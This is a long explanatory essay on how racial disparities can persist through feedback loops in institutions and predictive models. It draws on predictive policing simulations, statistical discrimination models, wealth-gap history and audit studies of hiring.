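# Feedback loops in decision systems as structural racism: how racial disparities persist without a discriminatory person or rule, and how they can be detected

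## What do "structural racism" and "feedback loop" mean?

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crime is most likely, based on a police department's records of past crime, and the department sends patrols there. Officers patrolling a street find offences that would otherwise go unrecorded. Adding these offences to the records raises the forecast for that street, which can happen even if the street has no more crime than one that isn't patrolled.

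Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined this in drug policing in Oakland, California. In the police records for 2010, two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. To estimate drug use without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By that estimate, drug use varied little across the city or between racial groups. They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software, on the police records. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

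In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac added feedback. For each day of 2011, they raised the number of crimes observed in every targeted location by 20 per cent and fed the extra crimes back to the algorithm. Its forecasts increasingly favoured the locations it had already targeted. The doubled rate for Black residents came from arrest records that existed before any software ran. Both results were simulated, since Oakland's police were not using the algorithm, and the 20 per cent is an assumption about how officers behave. The comparison of rates also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

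A feedback loop, as used here, occurs when a system's decisions change the data or the people that its later decisions depend on. Structural racism is the production of lasting racial disadvantage by institutions, rules and history working together, whether or not anyone intends it. Activists and sociologists developed the idea to explain why racial gaps in housing, schooling, pay and health outlasted the laws that had openly created them. The Oakland simulation can be compared to structural racism because its forecasts keep returning to the same neighbourhoods, even though race appears nowhere in the algorithm and no simulated officer is prejudiced. Prejudice may, however, have shaped the records the simulation started with.

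### Four things that are easy to confuse

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between racial groups, whatever its cause. Disparities can have several different causes, which require different evidence and different remedies.

Racial disparities can come from a prejudiced person or a discriminatory rule. A landlord who turns Black applicants away because he dislikes them treats people differently because of race, which lawyers call disparate treatment. A discriminatory rule has the same effect even when the clerk who applies it feels no dislike. Grant-Thomas and powell, of the Kirwan Institute at Ohio State University, give the example of the Federal Housing Administration, which insured American home mortgages. In the mid-twentieth century it backed sales in all-white neighbourhoods, and the federal government encouraged buyers to sign covenants against resale to non-white families. A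 fair-minded official who followed the underwriting manual would still have shut Black families out of home ownership.

A neutral rule can also have unequal effects. Many firms hire through their employees' acquaintances. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, cites an observational study of this practice in predominantly white firms. The firms were nearly 75 per cent less likely to hire a Black worker when they used referrals than when they used newspaper advertisements. The practice doesn't refer to race, but it passes on the racial make-up of the existing workforce through the people the workers know. Such an effect is called disparate impact if the rule lacks an adequate justification, and people disagree about what justification is adequate. The book's *Introduction* describes a 2016 investigation of Amazon's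 free same-day delivery, which found that in many American cities white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Amazon replied that it had chosen the neighbourhoods on cost and efficiency and that race was not a factor. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether the saving justifies the gap.

Several institutions can also produce a lasting disparity together. *What Is Structural Racism* (Franke, 2017) quotes as a classic statement a 1967 passage that links housing, schools and work. In it, families shut out of most housing live in segregated neighbourhoods, their children attend segregated and inferior schools, and poor schooling leads to badly paid jobs. This chain begins with an act of exclusion, and it becomes a loop if low pay keeps the next generation in the same neighbourhood. The disadvantage would then pass from one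 institution to the next even if the school admitted every local child, the employer applied one standard to every candidate, and the bank lent on income alone. The sociologist Barbara Reskin later made such links between institutions the centre of a theory of discrimination. Whether the loop can sustain itself is an empirical question. If each turn of the loop passes on only part of the disadvantage, the gap shrinks once the exclusion stops.

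### Where the term comes from

*Black Power* (1967), by Kwame Ture, a civil rights organiser then known as Stokely Carmichael, and Charles Hamilton, a political scientist, distinguishes individual racism from institutional racism with two examples from Birmingham, Alabama. Its example of individual racism is white terrorists bombing a Black church and killing children, which most of society condemns. The deaths of five hundred Black babies in the city each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care are its example of institutional racism, which draws far less condemnation because it "originates in the operation of established and respected forces in the society".

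Ture and Hamilton define racism as basing decisions and policies on race for the purpose of subordinating a racial group, and they write that institutional racism "relies on the active and pervasive operation of anti-black attitudes and practices". In their account, a given infant's death need not have a single culprit, but it still depends on prejudice. People often cite their book as the source of the idea that racism needs no racists, but the stronger claim that a disparity can continue after the prejudice has gone came later.

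In *Chronic Disparity*, a paper for a conference on race and public policy, Lawrence and Keleher (2004) define structural racism as the normalisation of historical, cultural, institutional and interpersonal dynamics that routinely advantage white people "while producing cumulative and chronic adverse outcomes for people of color". Its indicators are inequalities in power, opportunity, treatment and outcomes, "whether they are intentional or not". They add that structural racism is harder to locate in a particular institution because institutions reinforce one another.

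Disadvantage is cumulative when a setback in one part of life adds to setbacks in others, and chronic when it keeps coming back. Both patterns develop over time. A survey taken in a single year can measure the size of a gap, but by itself it can't show whether the gap is shrinking, holding steady or growing. This is why some researchers are interested in longitudinal data, which follow the same people, places or groups over time.

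It is hard to name a finding that would count against the Lawrence and Keleher definition, because it takes unequal outcomes as the indicator and allows nearly everything as a possible cause. It spans the whole of history, culture and economic life, and it treats individual and institutional racism as products of structural racism. Grant-Thomas and powell's definition is easier to test. By "structures" they mean the arrangements and interactions between institutions, and they call a social system structurally racist to the degree that its configuration promotes racially unequal outcomes. They use the image of a birdcage, where no single bar explains why the bird cannot leave, and anyone who inspects the bars one at a time will miss how they hold together. They also grant that personal bias, economic booms and recessions, and technological change affect racial inequality, so on their account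 a gap alone does not prove a structural cause.

They propose to define racism by its outcome, regardless of anyone's intent, and many people will object to that. A reader who reserves the word for hostile beliefs or deliberate acts can reject the label and still ask whether the mechanism exists.

Bailey, Feldman and Bassett (2021) state in *How Structural Racism Works* that there is no "official" definition of structural racism or of the related terms systemic and institutional racism. Dean and Thorpe (2022), in *What Structural Racism Is (or Is Not) and How to Measure It*, trace how health researchers have used these terms, sometimes interchangeably. They propose using "institutional" for racism within one type of institution, "systemic" as a general description of racialised systems of power, and "structural" only for racism that involves interaction between institutions. Residential segregation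 is the most common measure of structural racism in health research, but by Dean and Thorpe's standard, segregation alone measures institutional racism. A study can therefore have "structural racism" in its title without testing whether institutions reinforce one another.

### How a predictive model learns from its own decisions

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay. For each past loan, it has some facts x about the borrower, such as income and credit history, and a label y, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Training means searching for a function r whose scores r(x) come close to the labels, for instance by minimizing the sum of the squared differences (r(x) − y)². With enough data, r(x) approximates the share of borrowers with facts x who repaid. The lender then deploys the model by picking a threshold t and granting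 a loan when r(x) is above t. The model, the threshold and the staff who act on the result together make up a decision system.

Populations change, so the lender eventually retrains the model, fitting it again on data gathered since deployment. Those data contain no repayment records for the applicants it refused, so the lender never learns which of them would have repaid. Outcomes recorded only for people or places that an earlier decision selected are called selective labels. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in policing and in hiring, where employers learn only about the people they hired. The paper separates discovered incidents, which officers record because they were present, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the model sent the patrol.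 Reported incidents are distorted in a different way, because people who distrust the police report less, as Lum and Isaac point out.

The usual mathematics of prediction leaves out this feedback. In *Classification*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan state the assumption that actions based on the data x cannot influence the outcome y. Rain forecasts meet this condition, but forecasts used to deploy police or decide who gets credit often don't. A prediction that influences its outcome can also make itself wrong, as when an app predicts that a road will be clear and so many drivers take it that it jams. Feedback entrenches a disparity only when the decision produces more of the evidence that led to it.

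The labels a model is trained to predict can mislead even before any feedback loop begins. Nobody has a full record of who committed crimes, so developers use arrests instead, and an arrest depends on the officer's conduct as well as the suspect's. A model trained on arrests may score very well when tested against further arrests, but that score would be little evidence of how well it predicts crime. Some labels do record the outcome itself. For example, courts know exactly which defendants failed to appear for trial.

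### Why leaving race out is not enough

Excluding personal information about individuals and groups does not guarantee that a system is race-neutral, because other inputs can carry the same information as race. PredPol's founders called their system race-neutral because it used no such personal information, and they argued that this removed any concern about profiling.

Some of them do so only weakly. If a fact differs on average by a fifth of a standard deviation between two equally large groups, the best guess of a person's group from that fact alone is right about 54 per cent of the time. With 100 such facts, each independent of the others, the best guess is right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 400 about 98 per cent. Facts in real data overlap, so the exact figures would differ, but accuracy still rises as facts are added. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that in large data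 sets the sensitive trait is generally redundant, so training without it produces essentially the same classifier from the remaining inputs. In a segregated city, location alone may be enough, because it gives a model a good deal of information about race.

Deleting the stand-ins as well is rarely a clean solution, because many of them are relevant to the decision. In the textbook's example, the age at which someone began to program differs between men and women for social reasons, but it also bears on how much experience a candidate for a programming job has. An employer who discards it loses useful information, but keeping it allows the social difference between men and women to affect the score.

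This does not mean that a model is worse than the people it replaces. A 2002 study of mortgage lending, cited in the same paper, found that automated underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities. But we can conclude very little about a model's outcomes from the fact that race is not one of its inputs.

The sociological claim is that institutions can sustain a racial disparity after people and rules have stopped discriminating, and that only records over time will reveal it. We need to ask whether that claim is sound and, even if it is, whether the same reasoning holds for learned decision systems, whose outputs enter the data for their next round of training. Lum and Isaac could simulate 2011 with and without feedback and compare the results, but nobody can do that with a city's housing market, schools and employers.

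## Why can a racial gap outlast the discrimination that began it?

Suppose a law bars one racial group from owning property, so that its average wealth falls 100 units behind another group's, and a later government repeals the law. What happens next depends on how much of the gap carries over from one period to the next, and on what adds to it. A small model captures this:

next period's gap = (b + c) × this period's gap + u

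Here b is the share of the gap that people inherit, for instance because poorer parents leave less to their children, and c is the share that neutral rules add in response to the existing gap. For example, a bank that charges a higher interest rate to every borrower with a small deposit applies one rule to everyone, but the poorer group pays the higher rate more often and falls further behind. The term u is the amount added by new disparate treatment, by a person or a rule, whatever the size of the existing gap.

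| Case | Start | After 1 period | After 2 | After 5 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance alone (b = 0.7) | 100 | 70 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Fresh discrimination (b = 0.5, u = 20) | 100 | 70 | 55 | 42 | 40 |
| Inheritance and neutral rules (b = 0.7, c = 0.3) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With inheritance alone, each period passes on 70 per cent of the gap, so the gap eventually disappears. With fresh discrimination, the gap shrinks to 40 and stays there, because half of it (20 units) fades each period and new discrimination adds 20 units back. In the last case, b + c equals 1 and there is no new discrimination (u is zero). Inheritance passes on 70 per cent of the gap and the neutral rules add back the other 30 per cent, so the gap stays at 100 indefinitely even though nobody treats anyone differently because of race.

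The first two cases both go from 100 to 70 in the first period, so someone who saw only that step couldn't tell whether discrimination had ended.

Whenever b + c is below 1, the gap settles at u / (1 − b − c). Neutral rules can therefore magnify the effect of discrimination as well as replace it. Adding c = 0.3 to the case of fresh discrimination raises the settled gap from 40 to 100, although landlords and employers discriminate no more than before. A gap that has stayed at 100 for generations might be sustained without any current discrimination, or by a moderate amount whose effect neutral rules multiply.

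Without discrimination, the gap stays constant only if b + c equals exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. If the sum is slightly below 1, the gap fades, and if it is slightly above 1, the gap grows without limit, which no real gap does. But the fading can be very slow. At b + c = 0.95, half the gap remains after 13 periods, which is more than three centuries if a period is a generation of 25 years. People living through such a decline could hardly tell it from a permanent gap. A permanent gap is more plausible in models where the strength of the feedback changes with the size of the gap, since the gap can then grow for a while and level off.

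### Links between institutions

The model treats the gap as one number, but people can be behind in wealth, schooling, health and pay at once, and each of these affects the others. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal based his 1944 account of American race relations on this idea. He argued that white prejudice kept Black living standards low, and that white people then took those low standards as confirmation of their prejudice. He wrote that there was "no 'primary cause'" because everything caused everything else. Myrdal thought the process could also work in reverse, with a gain in schooling or income weakening prejudice and making further gains easier.

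Reskin (2012), in *The Race Discrimination System*, quotes Myrdal as a forerunner and complains that researchers after the 1960s overlooked his point. They specialised in one domain, such as housing or employment, and treated disparities in other domains as given. For example, a study of pay that compares Black and white workers with the same education leaves out any discrimination that affected pay through schooling. If housing, schooling and pay form a loop, a study of only one of them cannot explain even the disparity it measures.

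Reskin holds that a society has a race discrimination system if racial disparities exist in every domain, discrimination directly causes at least some of them, and the disparities in each domain affect and are affected by those in other domains. She argues that the United States meets all three conditions. As evidence of discrimination, she cites econometric studies that attribute between a quarter and a third of the Black–white wage gap to discrimination or racial hostility. She also cites a study which found that Los Angeles police were more likely to stop and frisk Black people than white people, even though frisks of Black people turned up weapons less often.

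In Reskin's theory, discrimination must cause some of the disparities, so the theory does not describe a society in which nobody discriminates. She also defines discrimination broadly, including automatic biases that people are unaware of and, following a 1971 Supreme Court decision, neutral practices with a disparate impact. Under this definition, the bank's rule about deposits would count as discrimination unless the bank could justify it. The dispute over whether disparities can persist "without discrimination" is therefore partly about what to call c, and people on both sides may accept the same arithmetic.

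Reskin adds that the linked disparities together produce über discrimination, her term for an effect that no single domain could produce. When Black people are behind in every domain at once, the pattern shapes what people believe about colour and worth, and those beliefs lead to more unequal treatment. In the model, part of u would then grow with the gap. Discrimination that responds to the gap in this way affects it over time in the same way as a neutral rule, since both add a share of the existing gap.

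Her evidence that disparities exist is stronger than her evidence of how strongly they are linked, and a real link can still be too weak to sustain a gap. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), the National Research Council, which advises the American government, described its own chapter on cumulative effects as "necessarily quite speculative", because hardly any study had measured an act of discrimination and then traced its consequences over time. The chapter reports some findings that fit the idea. Among pupils in Charlotte, North Carolina, who had scored in the top tenth in second grade, white pupils were about four times as likely as Black pupils to be in the highest English class by eighth grade. A difference remained after the researcher allowed for earlier achievement and family background. Other research found that the pay gap between Black and white graduates was small when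 they were first hired and grew in later years, though the council noted that this could have other explanations.

In *Reproducing Racism* (2014), the legal scholar Daria Roithmayr makes a stronger claim than Reskin by comparing white advantage to a monopoly. A firm that drives out its competitors by unfair means may keep the market after it starts to behave fairly, because its size now gives it lower costs or a larger network of customers. Roithmayr argues that white Americans similarly gained an early lead by excluding others, and that ordinary choices now preserve it, as when parents help their children buy houses and workers recommend people they know for jobs. She calls this lock-in, and it corresponds to the case where b + c is 1 or close to it and u is no longer needed.

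The comparison with a monopoly explains how lock-in could happen, but whether it has happened depends on how strong the links are. In *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"*, the economist McMillon (2024) works out how strong they would have to be. He starts from a world in which the effects of a past injustice fade by themselves, with a share δ of the disadvantage remaining in each period (0 < δ < 1). He then adds four mechanisms that could amplify the disadvantage.

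Two of them only delay the fading. One is spillover, in which a disadvantage in one domain creates a disadvantage in another. For example, unjust arrests have given Black applicants more criminal records, and employers reject applicants who have them. The other is what he calls synergy, in which an existing disadvantage makes a new shock more harmful. Families with few savings, for example, lose more in a housing crash. If the original disadvantage fades, its effects in the other domain fade too.

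The other two, reinforcement and social multipliers, can make a gap permanent. In reinforcement, each of two disadvantages worsens the other, as low wealth and a poor neighbourhood can. If p is the strength of the effect of wealth on neighbourhood and q the strength of the reverse effect, the disadvantage fades when δ + √(pq) is below 1 and persists otherwise. Social multipliers work the same way, but between people instead of domains. A worker whom an employer unfairly rejects can't tell her friends about openings at the firm, and their unemployment leaves her with fewer contacts who can tell her about jobs.

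A calculation shows why the links must run both ways for the gaps to last. If δ is 0.5, each gap would halve every period by itself. The wealth gap starts at 100 and the neighbourhood gap at 0. If wealth affects neighbourhood with strength 0.5 but neighbourhood has no effect on wealth, the wealth gap goes 100, 50, 25, 12.5. The neighbourhood gap rises to 50, stays there for one more period and then declines. If neighbourhood also affects wealth with strength 0.5, both gaps are 50 after one period and stay there permanently, because each loses 25 every period and gains 25 from the other's effect.

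McMillon does not estimate these strengths for the United States, so his condition shows what researchers would have to measure but does not establish that lock-in exists. He also leaves out any permanent outside source of injustice, so his model has no constant u. Above the threshold, his equations imply a gap that grows for ever, which he attributes to their being linear. Strong links between wealth and neighbourhood would also magnify a remedy, because a transfer of wealth would improve neighbourhoods too. A large enough transfer could start a cycle of improvement, while the effect of a small one would fade.

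### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

The theories so far begin with a gap that history created. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows that two groups of workers can end up unequal even if they start out identical. It belongs to the economic literature on statistical discrimination, in which employers don't dislike any group but use group membership to guess something they can't observe.

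In their model, workers first decide whether to invest in a skill. The cost of investing varies from worker to worker but has the same distribution in both groups. Employers can't see who has invested, so they decide whom to give a better job based on each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test. An employer gains from promoting a qualified worker and loses from promoting an unqualified one, so an employer who believes that few members of a group are qualified demands a higher test score from them.

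A numerical example illustrates how the higher standard affects workers. Suppose two thirds of qualified workers get an unclear test result and one third clearly pass, while one third of unqualified workers get an unclear result and two thirds clearly fail. The better job is worth 90 to any worker, and the cost of investing varies among workers, spread evenly between 0 and 100. An employer gains as much from promoting a qualified worker as he loses from promoting an unqualified one.

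If employers believe that 60 per cent of group W are qualified, they promote W workers with unclear results, because three quarters of those workers are qualified. Investing then raises a W worker's chance of promotion from one third to certainty. That increase is worth 60, so every worker with a cost below 60 invests, which is 60 per cent of the group, as employers expected. If employers believe that only 30 per cent of group B are qualified, they do not promote B workers with unclear results, because only 46 per cent of those workers are qualified. Investing then raises a B worker's chance of promotion from zero to one third. That increase is worth only 30, so 30 per cent of the group invest, again as employers expected.

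An employer who checked his belief about group B against his own records would find it accurate, and a B worker who declined to invest would have judged her prospects correctly. Yet the difference between the groups exists only because employers expected it. If they had believed that 60 per cent of both groups were qualified, that would have come true as well. The stereotype is a more convincing source of lasting inequality than a sum that happens to equal 1, because the unequal outcome recovers from small disturbances. Employers whose belief stays slightly below the level at which they would change their standard go on turning away the same workers.

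The employers in this model do discriminate, however. They hold two people with the same test result to different standards because of race, which is disparate treatment even without hostility. Coate and Loury therefore explain how discrimination can sustain itself without prejudice, but they do not show that a gap can survive once employers stop treating the groups differently. In their model, a lasting switch to one standard would end the gap, because workers with the same costs and prospects would invest at the same rate.

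A requirement to promote both groups at the same rate is less certain to work, because employers may meet it by lowering the standard for group B. In the example, the requirement can lead to equality, with 60 per cent of both groups investing. But if group B is less than a third of the workforce, employers may instead promote a third of the B workers who clearly fail. B workers then have a good chance of promotion without the skill, so only 40 per cent of them invest, and employers continue to believe, correctly, that the group is less qualified. Coate and Loury prove that either kind of outcome can occur under equally plausible conditions, and that affirmative action can make the stereotype worse.

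Experiments suggest that such beliefs are hard to dislodge. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) induced statistical discrimination between volunteers playing firms and workers, then paid the firms a subsidy for hiring from the disfavoured group. The subsidies almost eliminated discrimination while they lasted, but most of the gains disappeared after they ended. Long programmes had somewhat more lasting effects. Because a laboratory game lasts hours and its workers have little to invest, the experiment is a better test of the model's logic than of the labour market.

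### The wealth gap since 1860

These ideas can be tested over a long period in the United States, because slavery ended in 1865 and the Southern states' Jim Crow segregation laws ended in the 1960s. In *Wealth of Two Nations*, Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the ratio of white to Black wealth per person from censuses, Southern tax records and household surveys.

| Year | White wealth for each dollar of Black wealth |
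|---|---|
| 1860 | 56 |
| 1870 | 23 |
| 1922 | 11 |
| 1930 | 9 |
| 1950s | 7 |
| 2019 | 6 |

The figures for 1880 to 1940 are the least certain because they rest on tax records from a few states and on estimates made at the time. But several independent methods gave similar results. For example, data on homes and farms in 1930 gave a ratio of 8.8, compared with 9.1 in the main series.

Most of the narrowing happened early. Abolition itself accounts for about a quarter of the fall between 1860 and 1870, because slaveholders lost the wealth they had held in people. Falling land prices and the first property purchases by freed families contributed to the rest. The ratio kept falling through the decades when Southern states were passing Jim Crow laws, so a shrinking gap does not prove that discrimination has ended. In the model, too, a large gap shrinks under constant discrimination until it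 reaches the level the discrimination can sustain.

Wealth ratios behave differently from the wealth differences in the model. If two families own 10 and 560 units and the value of what each owns doubles, the ratio is still 56 to 1. Only new saving brings it down. If the poorer family saves 5 units a year and the richer family 10, the ratio falls to 38 after one year and 29 after two. The decline then slows, and the ratio cannot fall below 2, the ratio of their savings. A very unequal start therefore produces rapid early progress, then a long period of slow change, even if no one discriminates.

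Derenoncourt and her co-authors used a fuller version of this reasoning to estimate today's wealth gap if Black and white Americans had had the same savings and capital gains rates since the end of slavery. White wealth would still be about three times Black wealth, which is good evidence that a starting point can matter for more than 150 years. But the actual ratio is six, so Black Americans hold about 17 cents for each dollar white Americans hold, instead of the 33 cents they would hold under equal conditions. Derenoncourt and her colleagues link the slow progress before the 1960s to the seizure of Black property, exclusion from politics, and legal discrimination in land, labour and credit.

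From the 1960s to the 1980s the gap narrowed faster than the equal-conditions model predicts, and since then it has widened. This widening comes closest, of anything in the record, to the neutral term c. Black households hold nearly two thirds of their wealth in housing and very little in shares, and since 1950 share prices have risen five times as much as house prices. Every holder of a share gets the same return, but rising share prices have increased the lead of the group that already owned most of the shares. Black incomes also stopped catching up in this period, which the stock market doesn't explain.

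The change of direction after the 1960s is evidence against a strong version of lock-in, in which the gap would resist changes in the law. The gaps in literacy and health closed fastest after emancipation, while the income gap closed fastest during the Second World War and the civil rights era. If the links between these domains were very strong, one would expect the disparities to rise and fall more closely together.

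### Did the disadvantage of slavery die out?

A different comparison separates the effects of slavery from those of later discrimination. About one in eleven Black Americans was already free in 1860. Sacerdote (2005), in *Slavery and the Intergenerational Transmission of Human Capital*, compared the literacy, schooling and occupations of these free people's descendants with those of the descendants of people enslaved until the Civil War. The descendants of enslaved people caught up in roughly two generations.

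In the model's terms, this looks like inheritance alone, with a fairly low b. It is evidence against the idea that any disadvantage, once created, perpetuates itself. But both groups were Black and faced discrimination after 1865. As the National Research Council pointed out, Sacerdote did not examine differences between Black and white Americans, so his result does not show that the racial gap would have closed.

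Later work with better records complicates even the narrower finding. Althoff and Reichardt (2024), in *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress After Slavery*, linked individual census records from 1850 to 1940 and extended the comparison with neighbourhood data for 2000 and credit records for 2023. The censuses of 1850 and 1860 listed only free Black people by name, which made it possible to identify families who were free before the Civil War. Families enslaved until the war still have less education, income and wealth than families who were free earlier. The difference is almost half as large as the corresponding gap between Black and white Americans.

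Althoff and Reichardt explain the lasting gap by geography. Among families whose ancestors had lived in the same state, those enslaved until the Civil War were no worse off by 1940 than those freed earlier. That agrees with Sacerdote's finding that the effect of slavery faded. But most families enslaved until the war lived in the Deep South, where the strictest Jim Crow regimes later held them back again. To separate the effect of these regimes from that of a region's climate and economy, Althoff and Reichardt compared families freed on opposite sides of a state border. By 1940, families freed in Louisiana had 1.2 fewer years of education than families freed a few miles away in Texas, where Jim Crow was milder. The border differences appeared only after Jim Crow began, around 1880, and white families showed no such harm.

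Between 1914 and 1931, the Rosenwald programme built about 5,000 schools for Black children in the South. An earlier version of *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress After Slavery* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2023) found that access to one of these schools closed 80 per cent of the education gap that a strict Jim Crow regime had caused. It also found that white families with no measurable wealth or education in 1870 caught up with average white families much faster than Black families did. This suggests that a poor start was not enough by itself to keep a family behind.

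So the gap between these two groups of Black families lasted because new discrimination renewed it, as in the case where u is 20. Families' exposure to that discrimination depended on earlier discrimination, because slavery had determined where they lived when Jim Crow arrived, and Jim Crow then made it harder for them to leave. Althoff and Reichardt call this systemic discrimination, in which people face more discrimination now because they or their ancestors faced it before. This history supports Reskin's claim that forms of disadvantage are linked, but here openly discriminatory laws linked them.

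### Starting points or continuing differences?

The historical studies do not show what has sustained the gap since the civil rights laws. In *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2020) studied the income gap using records that covered nearly the whole American population from 1989 to 2015. Among children whose parents had the same income, Black children had lower incomes as adults than white children, on average, so poorer starting points do not fully explain the gap. Black children were also less likely to rise from the bottom of the income distribution and more likely to fall from the top.

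The income gap between Black and white Americans would therefore not close at present rates of mobility. Even if every Black and white family had the same income tomorrow, a gap would open again in the next generation. Hispanic Americans moved up at rates closer to those of white Americans, and their gap was shrinking with each generation, much as it would if inheritance were its only cause.

These findings differ from those of the wealth studies because wealth lasts and a family can pass it on whole, while each generation has to earn its own income. A large wealth gap can therefore persist long after its cause has gone, but an earnings gap between children of equally paid parents must have a cause that is still operating, or one that parental income doesn't capture.

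Chetty and colleagues found that Black boys grew up to have lower incomes than white boys from equally well-off families in almost every neighbourhood in the United States. Differences in parents' wealth, education and marital status explained little of this gap. There was no such gap in wages or employment between Black and white women whose parents had the same income. A neutral rule that worked through a family's savings or address would hold back sisters as well as brothers, so it can't be the whole explanation for a gap that appears only among men. But the study did not show that discrimination causes the gap.

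## Can structural racism be detected only by following outcomes over time?

Even with 25 years of records, Chetty and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the income gap between Black and white men. Yet people often describe tracking data over time as the way to find structural racism. An online encyclopedia's article on societal racism states that structural racism is harder to detect "because it requires data to be examined over time", and cites Lawrence and Keleher's definition as its source.

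Lawrence and Keleher make a different point, that structural racism is "more difficult to locate in a particular institution". This difficulty concerns where the cause lies, and they don't mention how long anyone would have to observe outcomes. They do call the outcomes cumulative and chronic, and a single measurement can't show that an outcome is chronic. That may be how the encyclopedia's contributors arrived at their version. But the charts that accompany the definition compare poverty, home ownership and credit refusals across groups without following any group over time.

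The two claims require different evidence. If the cause is spread over several institutions, a researcher has to study several of them, perhaps all at one date. If it works slowly, she needs records that cover many years. Researchers agree that repeated surveys can show that a gap lasts, but they disagree about what evidence can show why it lasts.

### How small effects add up

The National Research Council made the best case for longitudinal data. Most tests of discrimination examine one decision at one moment, such as whether an employer calls back two applicants who differ only in race. The council pointed out that a researcher might find a small effect at every stage, conclude that discrimination hardly matters, and miss the combined effect.

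Suppose employees must win eight promotions to reach the top of a company, and 50 per cent of white candidates but 47.5 per cent of Black candidates win each one. A small study of any single promotion, including the last, could easily miss a gap of 2.5 percentage points. But Black employees would reach the top at 66 per cent of the white rate, because 0.95 to the power of eight is 0.66. Counting the company's directors on a single day would reveal the shortfall, but not the stage at which it arose.

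Effects can build up within one domain in this way. The council also described how they build up across domains, as when a prison sentence interrupts a young man's schooling and later keeps him from getting jobs, and across generations. Parents who earned less because of discrimination may be unable to afford a district with good schools, and their children then do worse even if nobody ever discriminates against them.

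But small effects don't always accumulate. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which an employer slightly favours one of two almost equally promising workers. If the employer learns mainly from successes, the disadvantage corrects itself, because a favoured worker who produces no successes loses his lead and the other gets a chance. If the employer learns mainly from failures, the disadvantage grows, because the favoured worker keeps his place as long as he avoids failures. A test of the first hiring decision would find the same small difference in both cases. To tell whether the disadvantage will correct itself or grow, a researcher needs later data or good knowledge of how the employer learns.

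The council wrote that without longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time, progress on measuring cumulative discrimination "will not be possible". In its formal conclusion, it said only that measures from one point in time and one domain "may be insufficient". It also said that researchers need a theory of how a discriminatory act affects later outcomes and a credible way to identify when discrimination happened. The last requirement is often the hardest to meet, because people may fail to notice discrimination against them or see it where there was none, and a pay gap that remains after a researcher adjusts for schooling may have unrecorded causes.

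Very few studies met all three requirements in 2004, but researchers have since met them in some settings. Althoff and Reichardt, for example, used a theory of how Jim Crow held families back, census records that followed those families, and state borders that separated strict regimes from milder ones. Other economists have found ways to measure accumulation without following anyone over time.

### Measuring accumulation without following people

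Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, divide discrimination at any given decision into two parts. Direct discrimination occurs when the decision-maker treats two people with the same file differently because of their group, which is disparate treatment. Systemic discrimination is the disparity that arises because direct discrimination somewhere else has changed what is in the files. The two add up to total discrimination, the difference in treatment between members of two groups who were equally qualified at a starting point that the researcher chooses:

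total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

They tested this by sending fictitious applications to American automotive firms. The applicants had typically white or typically Black names, and either no work experience or one earlier job in the same industry. The table shows the share of applications that led to a callback.

| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
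| One earlier job | 31% | 27% |

A conventional test of experienced applicants would find a gap of 4 points. But the firms discriminated far more against beginners, so fewer Black applicants would get the first job that makes later employers treat them more equally. To estimate how many fewer, Bohren and her colleagues counted the openings in each area. They also surveyed 107 hiring managers, who expected 55 per cent of calls to beginners and 71 per cent of calls to experienced applicants to end in a job offer. They concluded that in an area with eight openings, the median, measuring only direct discrimination would miss nearly half of the total discrimination that applicants face in the second round.

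A rough calculation with their figures shows where that half comes from. Suppose every worker applies for eight first jobs and later for eight second jobs, and each application succeeds or fails independently. About 70 per cent of white workers and 45 per cent of Black workers then get a first job. The next table gives the chance of getting a second job, including for two hypothetical groups of workers who have one group's experience but are treated like the other.

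| | Experience at the white rate | Experience at the Black rate |
|---|---|---|
| Employers treat them as white | 82% | 78% |
| Employers treat them as Black | 71% | 62% |

The total gap is 20 points, from 82 to 62. The drop from 82 to 71 comes only from how employers treat the applicants, so 11 points are direct discrimination. The drop from 71 to 62 comes only from the experience the applicants bring, so the other 9 points, nearly half the gap, are systemic.

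The calculation can also be done in the reverse order. If the change in experience comes first, it accounts for only 4 points (82 to 78), and employers' treatment accounts for the other 16. The systemic share then falls from nearly half to a fifth, because experience helps Black applicants more than white ones. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter and offer the average of the two results as a third option. The total is the same in every case, so it is a firmer result than the share.

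These applicants were fictitious, so nobody could follow them from one job to the next. To calculate the systemic part, the researchers still needed three pieces of information about the earlier stage: how much employers discriminated against beginners, how often a call led to a job, and how much that job helped later.

This information can also come from someone else's study. In an earlier version of their paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) took it from the sociologist Devah Pager, who had found that Black applicants for entry-level jobs got less far in hiring than equally qualified white applicants. They gave hiring managers three sets of CVs. The first had white names, the second had Black names and the same amount of experience, and the third had Black names and the smaller amount of experience that Pager's results implied. The managers rated the first two sets about equally and the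 third lower, even though the researchers had told them about Pager's findings and how the differences in experience arose.

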